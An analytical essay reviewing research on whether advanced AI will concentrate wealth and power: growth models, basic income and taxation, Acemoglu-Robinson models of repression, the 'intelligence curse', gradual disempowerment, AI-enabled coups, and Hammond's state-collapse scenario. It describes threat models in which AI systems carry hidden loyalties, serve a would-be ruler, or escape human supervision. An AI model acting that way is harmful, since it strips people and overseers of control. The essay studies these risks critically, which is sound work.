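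This is a respectable economic argument for shared abundance without redistribution, but it works only while production still needs people. Trammell and Patel's model, in which wealth concentrates, starts from the point where production no longer needs them. Korinek and colleagues leave out advanced robots and stop at 2030, so we can't tell from their results which of these two cases a later economy would resemble.

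Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a public version of the model, reports that economists who read a draft disagreed about them. Some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated what the data already show. More than one thought the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. In the extreme scenario, AI's help with research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still depends on physical work and its benefits take decades to accumulate. Korinek and colleagues call this estimate a likely lower bound.

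### Brakes on growth

Even if diagnoses were free, a hospital would still need someone to bathe the patients. As diagnoses get cheaper, bathing takes up a larger share of the budget, so the total cost falls much less than the cost of a diagnosis. Korinek and colleagues model this by assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 across tasks.

With that number, if AI makes some tasks free and everyone moves to the rest, output can grow by a factor of at most 1 ÷ s², where s is the share of today's costs that goes to tasks AI cannot do. If tasks that make up half of today's costs became free, output could at most quadruple. At 90%, the limit would be a hundredfold, and at 99%, ten-thousandfold. How much abundance is possible therefore depends heavily on the last few tasks AI cannot do.

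Those same tasks keep wages up. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei expects that as long as AI is better at only 90% of a job, the other 10% will expand to employ almost everyone at higher pay. He thinks people will keep an advantage longest in physical work, and that in the long run AI will become so cheap and capable that this will no longer hold. If he is right, wages will stop spreading the gains from growth just as growth is fastest.

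Land and energy are harder to multiply than software. In earlier work with the economist Joseph Stiglitz, described in Darden's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, Anton Korinek considered the possibility that people will end up competing with machines for the same scarce resources. Suppose half of Ana's spending goes on rent, and everything else she buys falls to a tenth of its price. If her rent stays the same, her old way of life costs 55% of what it did. If data centres and richer neighbours bid her rent up to double, it costs 105%, and she is slightly poorer despite the cheaper goods.

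Some goods, such as the house with the best view in town, are valuable mainly because other people don't have them, and more production can't create more of them. According to O'Reilly's *AI and the Next Economy*, fashion and status display became a larger part of the economy when cloth became cheaper to make. Rudolf and Florence, in an essay on the benefits of AI, expect status contests to continue after machines have met everyone's basic needs, and cite the cut-throat social scene of upper-class Manhattan women. This doesn't trouble them much, because they think people should be free to have petty competitions. But political influence is also partly a good of this kind, because it depends on having more than one's opponents, so a person could have a hundred times today's income and still have less political influence than today.

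### Could charity alone provide for everyone?

L Rudolf L asks how rich American billionaires would have to be for 1% of their wealth to provide $500,000 for every person on Earth. The scenario is deliberately stingy, since it assumes that only the United States captures the wealth from AI, that its government gives nothing to the rest of the world, and that the billionaires give away only that 1%.

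For eight billion people, $500,000 each comes to $4,000 trillion. If that is 1% of the billionaires' wealth, they must own $400,000 trillion, roughly 70,000 times the $6 trillion or so that his figures imply they had when he wrote. Reaching that level takes about 16 doublings, which multiply wealth by 65,536. At 2% growth a year, 16 doublings take about 560 years. At 15%, the rate in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario, they take about 80 years, and if wealth doubled every three months, they would take four years. L Rudolf L measures wealth by what it buys for human needs, so a doubling that only raised the price of land would not count.

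The number of doublings needed depends little on how generous the donors are. It would be about 13 if they gave 10%, as Amodei has pledged to do, and about 19 if they gave 0.1%. But they must give something, and be willing to give it to strangers abroad. One commenter on L Rudolf L's essay argued that giving should be nearly painless, since a person can do little with a whole planet that they couldn't do with half. Another replied that the second half might pay for a life twice as long.

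L Rudolf L himself takes limited comfort from the calculation. As Adam Smith pointed out, nobody today relies on the baker's kindness for dinner, because the baker wants to be paid. People with nothing to sell would have to rely on kindness, and L Rudolf L wants to secure it while they still have some leverage. A later commenter suspects that concern for distant strangers depends on cultural forces nobody can predict, and that superintelligence would change the culture greatly. That seems a more serious weakness than uncertainty about the size of the gift, because the calculation still works if the gift is much smaller than assumed, but not if a generation of owners loses interest in giving.

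### What taxes would raise

A government can collect taxes without relying on anyone's goodwill. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) estimates AI's effect on the American federal budget over 30 years if Congress changed nothing. Official projections show federal debt rising from 101% of GDP to 175%.

| Scenario | GDP after 30 years | Lost workers | Who gets the extra income | Effect on debt, in points of GDP |
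|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rising tide | +16% | None | Everyone, in proportion | −39 |
| Greater inequality | +16% | None | The top fifth | −49 |
| Job losses, with new jobs | +16% | 2% | The top fifth | About −49 |
| Capital wins | +35% | 6% | Owners of capital in the top fifth | −49 |

Growth helps the budget in every row, though mostly not by raising more tax revenue. In the rising-tide scenario, higher revenue relative to GDP accounts for only 2 of the 39 points, while 30 come from spending that grows more slowly than the economy. For example, pensions already being paid rise with prices, not wages. The debt shrinks because the people who depend on government fall behind everyone else. Congress has usually kept much of this spending growing roughly as fast as GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory.

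In the last scenario, productivity growth gets twice the boost, but the debt falls no further because the extra income goes to owners of capital, which the United States taxes lightly. Dynan and colleagues assume a rate of about 15% on the new capital income, compared with an average of 25.9% for the top fifth of households. If some of the extra income went to well-paid workers instead, the debt would fall by 94 points.

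They also estimate that a universal basic income of $15,000 a year for every person would cost more than $5 trillion, nearly as much as all federal spending apart from defence and interest. That is almost twice the entire gain from AI in 2030 in the Anthropic Institute's substantial scenario, and about half the gain in its extreme scenario. A 15% tax on the extra capital income in the extreme scenario would raise around $1.6 trillion, or about a third of the cost. A basic income that Ana could live on therefore requires either very fast growth and much heavier taxes on capital, or decades of waiting.

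Congress might not raise those taxes. It has expanded health insurance for people on low incomes, but its tax cuts of 2017 and 2025 and its benefit cuts of 2025 increased inequality. On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander writes that he expects voters to tax idle billionaires as long as normal democratic rules still apply, which requires power to stay divided enough, or the government strong enough, that nobody can overthrow it. Even then, voters would mostly support benefits for themselves. L Rudolf L points out that states would find it hard to extend a basic income to foreigners, so a person's share might depend on their country of birth.

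People also want more from work than money. Dynan and colleagues cite a survey of 12,000 Americans about a future in which robots do almost any job better and more cheaply. Two thirds called it mostly a bad thing, because people need jobs for purpose and dignity. When asked how to provide incomes in such a world, 39% chose guaranteed public jobs and 31% chose a monthly payment.

### Who could take it back

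A donor cannot easily recover half a million dollars that someone has already banked, but can stop a yearly allowance at any time. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, apply this kind of thinking to public schemes. They set aside how much tax a state could raise and compare how much control each scheme gives people over the machines that produce the income. The table below runs from least control to most. (Basic services are not part of their ranking, but belong near basic income.)

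| Scheme | What people receive | Who could withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Gifts from the owners | Each donor |
| Universal basic income | Cash from the state | A legislature, or whoever controls it |
| Universal basic services | Free food, housing and care | The same, one service at a time |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends on shares the state owns | The government, by changing the payout or selling the shares |
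| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | A government willing to confiscate property |
| Basic capital with kill switches | Machines they can shut down | Someone able to disable the switches |

Dynan and colleagues explain why a public stake in companies is harder to undo than a tax. A president and a narrow majority in Congress can cut a tax rate, but giving up the stake would face larger political and legal obstacles. Companies also have less reason to hide profits from the public if the public is a shareholder, since they dodge taxes to pay their shareholders more.

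A sovereign fund could concentrate power by making the government a large owner of the AI companies. Trammell and Ho note that a democratic fund using its votes aggressively might give citizens more say than millions of small, scattered holdings. But a government that had stopped being democratic could use those votes just as effectively. Giving shares to individuals avoids this problem, but people may sell them or invest badly, so most such proposals restrict what owners can do.

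The oddest proposal is to give citizens kill switches, an idea that Trammell and Ho admit might sound cartoonish. They include it to show what full control would mean. Once robots do the work and strikes have no effect, citizens could use the switches to stop some of the machines. These could include machines that run a hospital, and Trammell and Ho accept that a badly designed version would carry immense risks.

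These arguments may be too pessimistic about basic income. Trammell and Ho observe that nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose labour the market doesn't value much, especially the elderly. Rich taxpayers also keep one another from cheating, because their taxes fund the courts that punish those who do. Pensions are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because most pensioners used to work and most workers expect to become pensioners.

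None of these schemes includes a right to use AI. Ana could own shares in the company that suspended her account, collect her dividends, and still be unable to book an appointment with her doctor. To regain access to AI, she would need a competing provider, a model she could run herself, or a court that the company had to obey.

### Plenty from a benevolent AI

The hardest case for the sharing claim is a provider that really is kind. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei considers what might replace wages once AI outdoes people at everything, and suspects that a basic income would be only a small part of it. One alternative he mentions is a capitalist economy of AI systems that would give people huge amounts of resources according to what the systems think "makes sense to reward in humans", a judgement ultimately derived from human values. He presents this as one guess among several, says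 they all have "tons of possible problems", and warns that exploitative versions are possible.

Boaz Barak, in *All Watched Over* (2026), replies that this puts AI systems in the position of parents who provide for their human children and decide when to reward or punish them. To Barak, that looks rather close to a benevolent dictator. He accepts that AI will become far more intelligent than people, but he denies that it should therefore rule, or that only a government and a few laboratories should have it. The United States has done well for 250 years, he argues, because of checks and balances and not because its presidents were saints or geniuses. A well-behaved AI is likewise no substitute for a democratic process. (Barak works on AI safety and has ties to OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, though he says he speaks only for himself.)

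This objection applies almost equally whether the AI acts for itself or for an owner. *The Enlightened Absolutists* treats both as problems of unchecked power, which political thinkers have worked on since Plato. If the systems reward good neighbours, someone has to decide whether organising a protest makes Ana a good neighbour. She might be treated well for her whole life and still have no way to contest that decision.

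The best reply to Barak is that an AI could hand out resources without having the last word about them. Markets and employers already determine what gets rewarded, usually without anyone's permission, and people put up with it because they can change jobs and because laws limit what employers may do. Amodei's suggestion involves many AI systems, which might compete as employers do. Elsewhere in the essay, he imagines AI that gets people everything the law entitles them to and monitors police and courts for violations of their rights. An AI in that role would be more like a pensions office than a dictator. Voters would set the rules, judges would hear appeals, and Ana's payments would continue until her hearing.

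The reply succeeds if people can overrule the AI, without its help, when it disagrees with them. Several systems that run copies of one company's model would not provide much of a check, since an update from that company could change all their judgements at once. Payments that depend on good conduct are also riskier than unconditional payments, because they give the payer a reason to keep judging people. A system could reduce that risk by guaranteeing everyone a decent income by law and letting the AI control only the rewards above it.

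Barak's own alternative is for companies to build and deploy AI in ways that distribute its power widely. But he accepts that greater intelligence takes ever larger and more expensive data centres, and his alternative is incomplete because he doesn't say who would make their owners share them. Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues for competition policy and changes in political institutions. Without these measures, he says, inequality would be far greater than any seen so far, and the AI-driven take-off in growth might never happen.

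## Whether rulers would still need the population

Competition policy, taxes on capital and courts that can restore a suspended account all require a government that sides with ordinary people. The main political argument for expecting concentrated control is that governments have done so partly because they needed ordinary people, and that AI could end that need.

Rulers have needed work, taxes, military service and consent from their populations. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, think this need explains much of what modern states do for people. A country that wants to compete economically has to educate its workers, and one that raises a mass army has to give its soldiers some reason to fight. Even tax collection relies mostly on people paying without coercion. Dictators need less from their people, but they still need humans to staff the police, and they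 cannot do too much harm to the groups those police come from.

| What rulers have needed | What it lets people do | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Strike | AI systems and robots |
| Taxes | Demand a say in how the state spends | Taxes on the profits of AI companies |
| Military and police service | Refuse orders or change sides | Autonomous weapons and automated surveillance |
| Consent | Protest, obstruct, revolt | Software in place of officials, and early warning of unrest |

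The last two rows probably matter most. A government that got all its revenue from AI companies would still have to worry about soldiers refusing to fire on a crowd, but one with an obedient robot army could ignore the crowd, at least until people stopped working. Consent also includes the cooperation of clerks, inspectors and judges, who use their own judgement when they apply the law. A state that replaces them with software loses people who could have delayed carrying out its orders.

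### Why elites share power

The best-known formal account of this bargain is Acemoglu and Robinson's *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006). They ask why a rich elite that runs a country would ever give poor people the vote, since the poor will use it to tax the rich. They argue that the elite does so out of fear, because poor citizens can strike, riot and eventually revolt. The elite can respond by repressing them, promising them money or sharing power with them.

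The elite usually loses less by promising the poor money than by giving up power, but the poor may not believe the promise. They can threaten the elite only at certain moments, such as during a war or a slump, and once the moment passes the elite can take the money back. Democracy is harder to reverse because it lets the poor majority set the taxes. The elite therefore democratises when revolution is a real threat, its promises are not credible, and it would lose more from repression than from democracy.

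This example uses Acemoglu and Robinson's rules with invented numbers. A country has 100 people and a total income of 1,000. Ten rich people earn 55 each, and ninety poor people earn 5 each. A revolution would destroy 45% of the economy and let the poor divide the rest, about 6.1 each. That is more than the 5 they earn now, so they will revolt unless something changes.

The poor would prefer a 50% tax on all income, with the revenue shared equally. Taxation wastes some income, and the waste grows with the rate. In this example a 50% tax wastes 12.5% of the country's income, and a higher rate would leave the poor worse off than a 50% tax would. The 50% tax would raise each poor person's income to 6.25, slightly more than they would get from revolution. If the rich only promise the tax and the poor see an even chance that they will keep their word, each poor person can expect only about 5.6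 on average, so the poor revolt. In a democracy the poor impose the tax themselves and have no reason to revolt. The tax leaves each rich person with 31.25, a loss of 43%.

In the basic version of the model, repression always works but destroys a fraction of everyone's income. The rich choose repression whenever that fraction is below 43%.

| What the rich do | Each rich person gets | Each poor person gets |
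|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or only promise money (revolution follows) | 0 | 6.1 |
| Share power | 31.25 | 6.25 |
| Repress, at a cost of 60% | 22 | 2 |
| Repress, at a cost of 20% | 44 | 4 |

The rich prefer democracy when repression costs 60%. If automated surveillance and robot guards cut the cost to 20%, the rich switch to repression without having become any crueller or greedier.

Rising inequality can also lead the rich to choose repression over democracy. Suppose repression still costs 60%, but automation raises the rich people's share of total income from 55% to 82%. The poor would now vote for an 80% tax, which would cost the rich 74% of their income, so repression would be cheaper for them even at 60%. The rise in capital's share that Trammell and Patel expect would therefore favour repression, as would a fall in the cost of repression. Acemoglu and Robinson find that elites democratise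 only at middling levels of inequality, because citizens of a very equal country have little to gain from a revolt. They cite two statistical studies from 2004 that give this pattern tentative support.

Some of the countries that lead in AI are already democracies, so the question there is whether an elite would overthrow democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, apply much the same reasoning to coups. Democracy redistributes income, which gives the rich a motive to overthrow it, and very unequal countries may swing back and forth between democratic and nondemocratic rule. The motive is weaker when the elite's wealth is hard to tax. If owners of AI can easily move their investments abroad, as Trammell and Patel fear, they have less reason to overthrow democracy, but only because it can't tax them much.

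The basic model treats repression only as a cost and leaves out the soldiers who carry it out. But the Romanian government failed to suppress protests in December 1989 because the army sided with the demonstrators and only the secret police stayed loyal. AI may therefore matter more for making repression reliable than for lowering its cost.

Acemoglu and Robinson (1999), in *Democratization or Repression?*, distinguish three kinds of elite by strength. A tough elite can put down any revolt without losses, so it concedes nothing. A flexible elite can win a fight but would suffer heavy losses, so it makes a limited concession, such as votes for the middle class. A weak elite would lose, so it accepts full democracy. If the poor cannot tell which kind they face, a limited concession may look like weakness and set off the revolt it was meant to prevent. Elites may then avoid half-measures and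 leave the poor, in Machiavelli's phrase, "crushed or pampered", by choosing either repression or full democracy.

If AI made repression easy and certain to work, every elite would take a hard line. During the transition, when nobody knows how well the new systems work, a government might also hesitate to offer protesters even a modest basic income for fear of looking frightened.

### The intelligence curse

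Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, apply a similar idea to companies as well as states. (Rudolf Laine is the L Rudolf L who argued that capital will matter more than ever after AGI.) Their argument has roughly five premises:

1. AI will do nearly all paid work better and more cheaply than people. In large firms, this starts with fewer entry-level hires and continues with layoffs of junior staff and then managers. In a few firms, it ends with a board that replaces the chief executive.
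2. Income from AI will resemble income from oil. It takes immense capital to obtain, a few companies and states will control it, and they can collect it without a productive population.
3. Powerful organisations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because people affect who stays in power.
4. Once AI brings in the money, spending on schools, wages or welfare no longer earns a return.
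5. Organisations mostly do what their incentives favour, and those that don't will lose to rivals that do.

Drago and Laine argue that, by default, the powerful will neglect most people, as the governments of some oil-rich states do. They think people can still avoid this outcome.

Economists dispute the first premise most. But even if it is true, the third premise leaves a gap, because people who earn nothing can still vote. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: the moral ideas of the Enlightenment, the wealth and technology that made help affordable, and the incentives. They expect AI to add to the wealth and technology and to have a complicated effect on the moral ideas. The curse would therefore occur only if the loss of incentives outweighed moral ideas that may survive and help that will be cheaper than ever.

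The low cost of helping people also weakens the fifth premise. Looking after its people puts a state at a competitive disadvantage only if doing so is expensive. A country that spent 2% of its output on keeping everyone comfortable would be at little disadvantage against a country that spent nothing. This makes starvation less likely than the oil comparison suggests, but it does little to give people power. A government could be willing to pay to feed everyone and still decide that it would lose too much by letting them choose the government.

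Schools and open borders seem more at risk than food. Drago and Laine point out that the main incentive to admit immigrants is economic and disappears when human work has no market value. The economic reason to train a child for a job that AI does better mostly disappears too, although parents and voters might want schools for other reasons.

To break the curse, Drago and Laine propose to protect society against AI-assisted catastrophes, spread AI widely and strengthen democratic institutions. Protection comes first partly because, if people fear that anyone with a powerful model could cause a disaster, they will want a few trusted organisations to control all such models, which Drago and Laine want to avoid.

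### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start with the broader claim that economies, states and cultures serve human wishes fairly well, but nothing about these systems guarantees that they will. People keep them responsive partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly without trying, because the systems cannot run without them. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and roughly 60% of GDP has gone to labour for more than a century, so the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people.

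If AI takes over the work, people's influence as workers and consumers weakens, because strikes by replaceable workers threaten nobody and consumers without wages have little to spend. Some institutions already profit from harming people, and AI would help them do it more effectively. Trouble in one system also spreads to others, as when the tobacco industry spent decades using its money to shape both laws and attitudes to smoking. If the economy, the state and culture drift away from human interests together, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the ability to command resources or influence events.

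In the milder version of the scenario, incomes rise, crime falls and public services improve. Elections continue, but politicians ask AI systems what to legislate, how to word it and even what the current law is. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to buy necessities even though the economy is rich by standard measures.

Kulveit and colleagues think a basic income would not solve the problem, because it moves the burden from the economy to the state. A government that depends on its people's taxes has a reason to keep them productive and cooperative. If it instead pays everyone an allowance out of AI profits, it gains economic leverage over them, as Ana found when her payments stopped.

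This could happen without anyone planning it. A ministry might automate its benefits office because software is faster, and a company might let AI choose its suppliers because its competitors do. Each decision may be sensible for the people who make it. Kulveit and colleagues do not think making individual AI systems obedient would be enough to stop the process, and they say nobody has a plausible plan for doing so.

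The two theories share an explanation of why most people would lose influence, but they differ over who would gain it. In the intelligence curse, particular people own or govern the AI systems and stop caring about everyone else. In gradual disempowerment, those people may lose control as well. Their AI systems would work too fast and on too large a scale for humans to supervise closely, and organisations that insisted on supervision would fall behind. A president, for example, might keep signing whatever the system recommended because she could not follow the reasoning behind any of her options.

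That outcome would not count as concentrated control, since no small group of humans would be deciding anything. Ana could not easily tell the difference, because a suspended account looks the same whether a minister ordered the suspension or nobody did. But the difference matters a great deal for remedies, because voters or rivals can remove a minister, while removing an official who merely approves an AI system's recommendations changes very little.

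### Deliberate seizure of power

Someone could also concentrate control deliberately. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar studied this possibility in a 2025 report on AI-enabled coups for the research organisation Forethought. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, discusses the same concern in a wider context.

People who try to seize a government today need many others to help, or at least to stand aside, and any of them may refuse. Large projects have also needed large workforces. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, employed 130,000 people at its peak. AI could let a small group do a great deal without persuading anyone else. Hadshar is particularly concerned about AI systems that obey an individual instead of the law, systems with loyalties that their users don't know about, and access to the most capable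 models being limited to a few people.

Coups almost never happen in mature democracies, partly because they need so many people to cooperate. That record is somewhat reassuring, but it may be a poor guide to a world in which coups don't need as much cooperation. Drago and Laine are unsure whether AI would make coups easier or harder. Fewer people would have to go along with an order to an automated army, but software can also enforce limits on who may give which orders more strictly than custom does.

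Seizing one institution would still fall well short of controlling everything. Hadshar notes that no country earns more than a quarter of world income and no company earns as much as 1%. She expects a takeover to be most dangerous when combined with extreme wealth and a public that cannot find out what is going on, because each of the three makes the others easier. The experts she consulted disagree about which matters most. Several things could keep power spread out, including strong competition between AI companies and slower progress that lets laggards catch up.

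| | Intelligence curse | Gradual disempowerment | Deliberate seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The powerful stop earning a return on people | Institutions stop depending on people | A small group stops needing helpers |
| Does anyone intend it? | Not necessarily | No | Yes |
| Who ends up in control? | Owners and governments | Possibly no human | The group that acted |
| Likely speed | Years to decades | Decades, perhaps | Possibly very fast |

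One route can also make another easier. A government that has replaced its soldiers and officials with AI to save money has removed the people who might have resisted a seizure of power. Unlike the other two routes, seizure does not require AI to replace payroll clerks and electricians. Replacing the relatively few people whose refusal would stop a coup might be enough, so a seizure could become possible while most people still have jobs.

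### Are law and democracy only servants of capital?

"Permanent underclass" is online shorthand for people who own nothing when AI replaces labour and never get another chance. The AI policy writer Séb Krier objects that the idea treats law and democracy as mere tools of capital. If he is right, anyone who predicts that ordinary people will lose their power because they lose their wages is assuming that their votes and legal rights never had any effect of their own.

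Some historical evidence supports this charge. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that large steps towards democracy in Britain, France and Sweden led to large increases in redistribution. Legislatures took money from the owners of capital. Officials also obey courts every day without calculating the consequences of disobedience, and people in stable democracies seem to value elections for their own sake.

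But Acemoglu and Robinson argue that those elites gave up power because the poor could threaten them, so the same history also supports the pessimists. It shows that law can restrain the rich, but not that it could still do so if the threat disappeared. Kulveit and colleagues would add that bailiffs, police officers and clerks carry out a court's rulings, and that the force of those rulings might change if one company's software replaced all of these people.

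Nobody knows how much influence votes give people who have no other source of power. Kulveit and colleagues say that people's indirect influence is hard to recognise because no one has ever seen a society without it. That is a fair warning, but it also means that their own prediction has never been directly tested. Krier's charge is strong against the claim that the loss of wages must end democracy, but weaker against the more modest and still worrying claim that democracy would lose some of its defences.

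### Would people put up with it?

Petr Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that gradual scenarios lack the social mechanisms that would make them plausible. Every feedback loop in them makes matters worse and people hardly push back, whereas people in real societies notice what is happening to them, argue about it and organise. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s.

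Jedlička sees early signs of the same thing now, such as hunger strikes against AI companies, attempts to sabotage training data and the American screenwriters' strike of 2023, which won rules on AI. AI also threatens highly skilled professionals, who may organise better than weavers did. He can imagine politics dividing between a bloc that lives off the AI industry and a movement of people the industry has harmed. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to diverge, which would make a single worldwide slide into powerlessness less likely.

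Kulveit and colleagues describe in detail a mechanism for the gradual scenarios: those who keep humans in charge lose out to competitors who don't. They mostly leave out resistance, and Jedlička is right that resistance makes a smooth and uniform decline less likely. Outcomes would probably differ between countries, and some might keep people in important roles by law.

Resistance may still fail. Jedlička concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. The screenwriters had leverage because studios needed their scripts, and a strike would have much less force if AI could write scripts that audiences liked just as much. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, rulers facing unrest grant democracy when repression is expensive and repress more when it is cheap. A violent backlash against AI could therefore give a government the motive and the excuse to automate its police.

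### Acting before the leverage is gone

A more hopeful reply is that none of these changes has fully happened yet. Most adults in rich countries still work, pay taxes and vote, so they could secure their position before they lose the means to do so. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI advisers might help solve many problems later, but that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI starts to enormously accelerate technological progress.

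Acemoglu and Robinson's theory gives some guidance on what to ask for. In the fuller version of their model, the threat of revolution comes and goes. Let *q* be the chance that it is present in any later year, and β the weight people give to next year compared with this one. An elite that keeps power redistributes only when it feels threatened, while a democracy does so every year. At the same tax rate, the elite's offer is therefore worth 1 − β(1 − *q*) times as much as democracy.

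If β is 0.9 and there is a threat in half of all years, the elite's offer is worth 55% as much as democracy. If the threat will never return, the offer is worth only 10% as much, because the poor can count on just one year's payment. AI that made revolt and strikes hopeless would create the second case. A generous basic income promised by an AI company or a government would then be worth least to the people who depended on it. While they still have leverage, they would do better to demand a lasting say in who controls the machines than to demand money.

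New institutions also need protection, since an elite that can easily repress people can also repeal a constitution. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that governments could create physical obstacles by ensuring that data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries, and that many parties have access to the most advanced AI. Someone trying to take control would then have to overcome several states and companies with comparable systems, even if the public could no longer resist by itself.

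Many powerful people might support such limits. Hadshar observes that most people who hold power today would lose it if one rival took everything, and none of them can yet be sure of winning. A company that expects to come third has good reason to want rules that bind whoever comes first. That reason weakens once one company is clearly ahead, so the best time for powerful people to agree on limits may pass before most workers have lost their jobs.

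Voters have the harder problem of noticing in time. Hadshar warns that rapid AI progress could make elections too infrequent to have much influence, and that misinformation could distort them. The milder form of gradual disempowerment would also feel like prosperity for years. A voter with a rising income, safer streets and faster medical care has little reason to make the control of data centres her main issue, even though her vote may never again have as much influence.

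## Arguments that AI weakens the state

In the theory behind the cyberpunk scenario, AI may weaken the state so much that nobody rules, whereas the worry that rulers will stop needing the population assumes that somebody still will. Samuel Hammond, who works on technology policy in Washington, gave what is probably the fullest statement of this theory in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays published by the Foundation for American Innovation. Hammond thinks AI puts liberal democracy "on a knife edge" between a surveillance state and political collapse. If governments adapt as slowly as they usually do, he expects them to break up or shrink to a few core functions, while private groups take over the rest.

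### How a public service changes hands

The economist Ronald Coase argued that companies employ people because finding outsiders, bargaining with them and checking their work can cost more than doing the work in-house. In his second essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond applies this reasoning to governments. A factory's neighbours could in principle negotiate with its owner over smoke, but there are too many of them for this to be practical, so the state taxes the smoke. If AI agents could negotiate and enforce such agreements at almost no cost, people would need the state less.

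His example, in the third essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, is the taxi. Someone who hails a cab can't tell whether the driver is any good, and checking would be more trouble than the ride is worth, so cities licensed drivers. Smartphones then cut all three of Coase's costs, because an app could find the nearest driver, quote a price, track the route and collect ratings. Ride-hailing companies could adopt all this as fast as they could write the software, and they outpaced the licensing system. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to about 10% in five years. The public commission that regulated taxis remained, but private companies now decided who could drive and who could ride on most trips.

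Hammond expects AI to repeat this in one service after another. In his scenario for the 2030s, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, so businesses take their disputes to AI arbitrators that can rule in an afternoon. Shoppers trust automated insurers more than government food inspectors. Tax revenue falls as income moves from workers to owners, whose AI accountants make their tax returns harder to audit. Neighbourhoods buy drones and link up their doorbell cameras. By the 2040s, many American cities have turned themselves into company towns with checkpoints, and militias and drug cartels roam the areas between them.

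Hammond's argument for checkpoints depends on fear as well as convenience. To illustrate the fear, Hammond imagines cheap glasses that can see through walls and clothes. People could get used to being seen naked, line their walls with lead, or have the state inspect everybody's glasses. AI already resembles the glasses in some ways. It can identify people by their walk and work out what someone is typing from the sound of the keys. Most people would not misuse such powers, but a small minority can lead to rules for everyone. Fewer than 2% of Americans have a peanut allergy, for example, yet many shared spaces ban peanuts. Hammond therefore expects more places to operate like airports, where travellers accept a search as a condition of entry.

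Private owners have a legal advantage in running such places. If AI produced a nearly perfect lie detector, the American Constitution would still let a defendant refuse the test, but a landlord could test an applicant by filming their face. Hammond thinks legal limits like this will shift the strictest monitoring into private hands, and that private groups will adopt AI faster in any case.

The taxi example is good evidence that companies can take over regulation from cities, but much weaker evidence that they can take over the use of force. A ride-hailing company can ban a violent passenger, but it has to call the police to arrest one. The cyberpunk scenario requires companies to take over the use of force too. Hammond describes a world in which this has happened, but he explains how it would happen in less detail than he explains the change in taxi regulation.

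Some of Hammond's own evidence also suggests that technology can strengthen the state. He cites a study by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, who looked at the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905, as railways and telegraph lines reached different places at different times. The new lines made it easier for politicians to monitor distant officials, which helped the bureaucracy grow. Hammond's prediction that AI will have the opposite effect depends on both the legal limits on governments and their slower adoption of AI. A legislature could change either, and the limits hardly bind a dictatorship, so his prediction applies to liberal states that fail to reform.

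### The printing press and the English Civil War

As a baseline, Hammond expects widely available AI to be at least as destabilising as the printing press. He concedes that the English Civil War had many causes but thinks the spread of print was the main one. Printing let religious dissenters find one another and organise against the Church, while Parliament was challenging the king's authority. Within a few years the country went from pamphlets to mass violence and the execution of Charles I.

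The timing is a problem for this argument, because the printing press was about two centuries old by then. Hammond replies that the war came just as printed output took off. This is plausible, but an effect delayed by two hundred years is hard to link to its cause, and the comparison gives little idea of when AI would have a similar effect.

He also says that legal controls on the press all but collapsed in 1643, which seems to be a mistake. They collapsed in 1641, when Parliament abolished Star Chamber, the royal court that enforced them. The correct date supports his account of the war's causes, because it puts the flood of uncensored pamphlets before the fighting began in 1642. But it weakens the comparison with a state that withers away, because Parliament, which had gained from weak controls, built stronger ones as soon as it needed them. In 1643 it brought back press licensing, which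 John Milton opposed in *Areopagitica*, and introduced a new excise tax to pay for its army.

Hammond acknowledges that the story ends with a stronger state. Across Europe, rulers raised armies, professionalised tax collection and threatened their neighbours, who had to do the same or be conquered. Hammond gave up his teenage anarchism when he realised that, without some dramatic change in technology, a patchwork of small private jurisdictions would "quickly snap back" into centralised states. The same could happen to his company towns. A city with checkpoints and a few hundred drones is a tempting target for a neighbour with a few thousand, and in his scenario for the 2040s strong states do conquer failed ones.

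So the printing press is better evidence for a period of disorder than for a lasting cyberpunk society. That period could still be long. England took 46 years to get from the outbreak of civil war to the settlement of 1688, which put lasting limits on the crown. Ana, the payroll clerk, is in her forties and might not live to see the end of a period that long.

### The narrow corridor

*AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) gives equal attention to the surveillance state and the collapse of the state. It borrows the idea of a "narrow corridor" from a 2019 book by Acemoglu and Robinson. A free society needs a state strong enough to keep order and a population organised enough to restrain it. A state that is too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan", while one that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan", and people lose their freedom to whoever is strongest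 locally. The corridor is narrow because the state and the population both keep trying to gain power, and new technology can suddenly help one of them.

Bullock and colleagues expect AI to help both. The direction a country takes depends on conditions roughly like these.

| | Towards a despotic state | Towards an absent state |
|---|---|---|
| Who adopts AI faster | Government agencies | Firms, citizens and armed groups |
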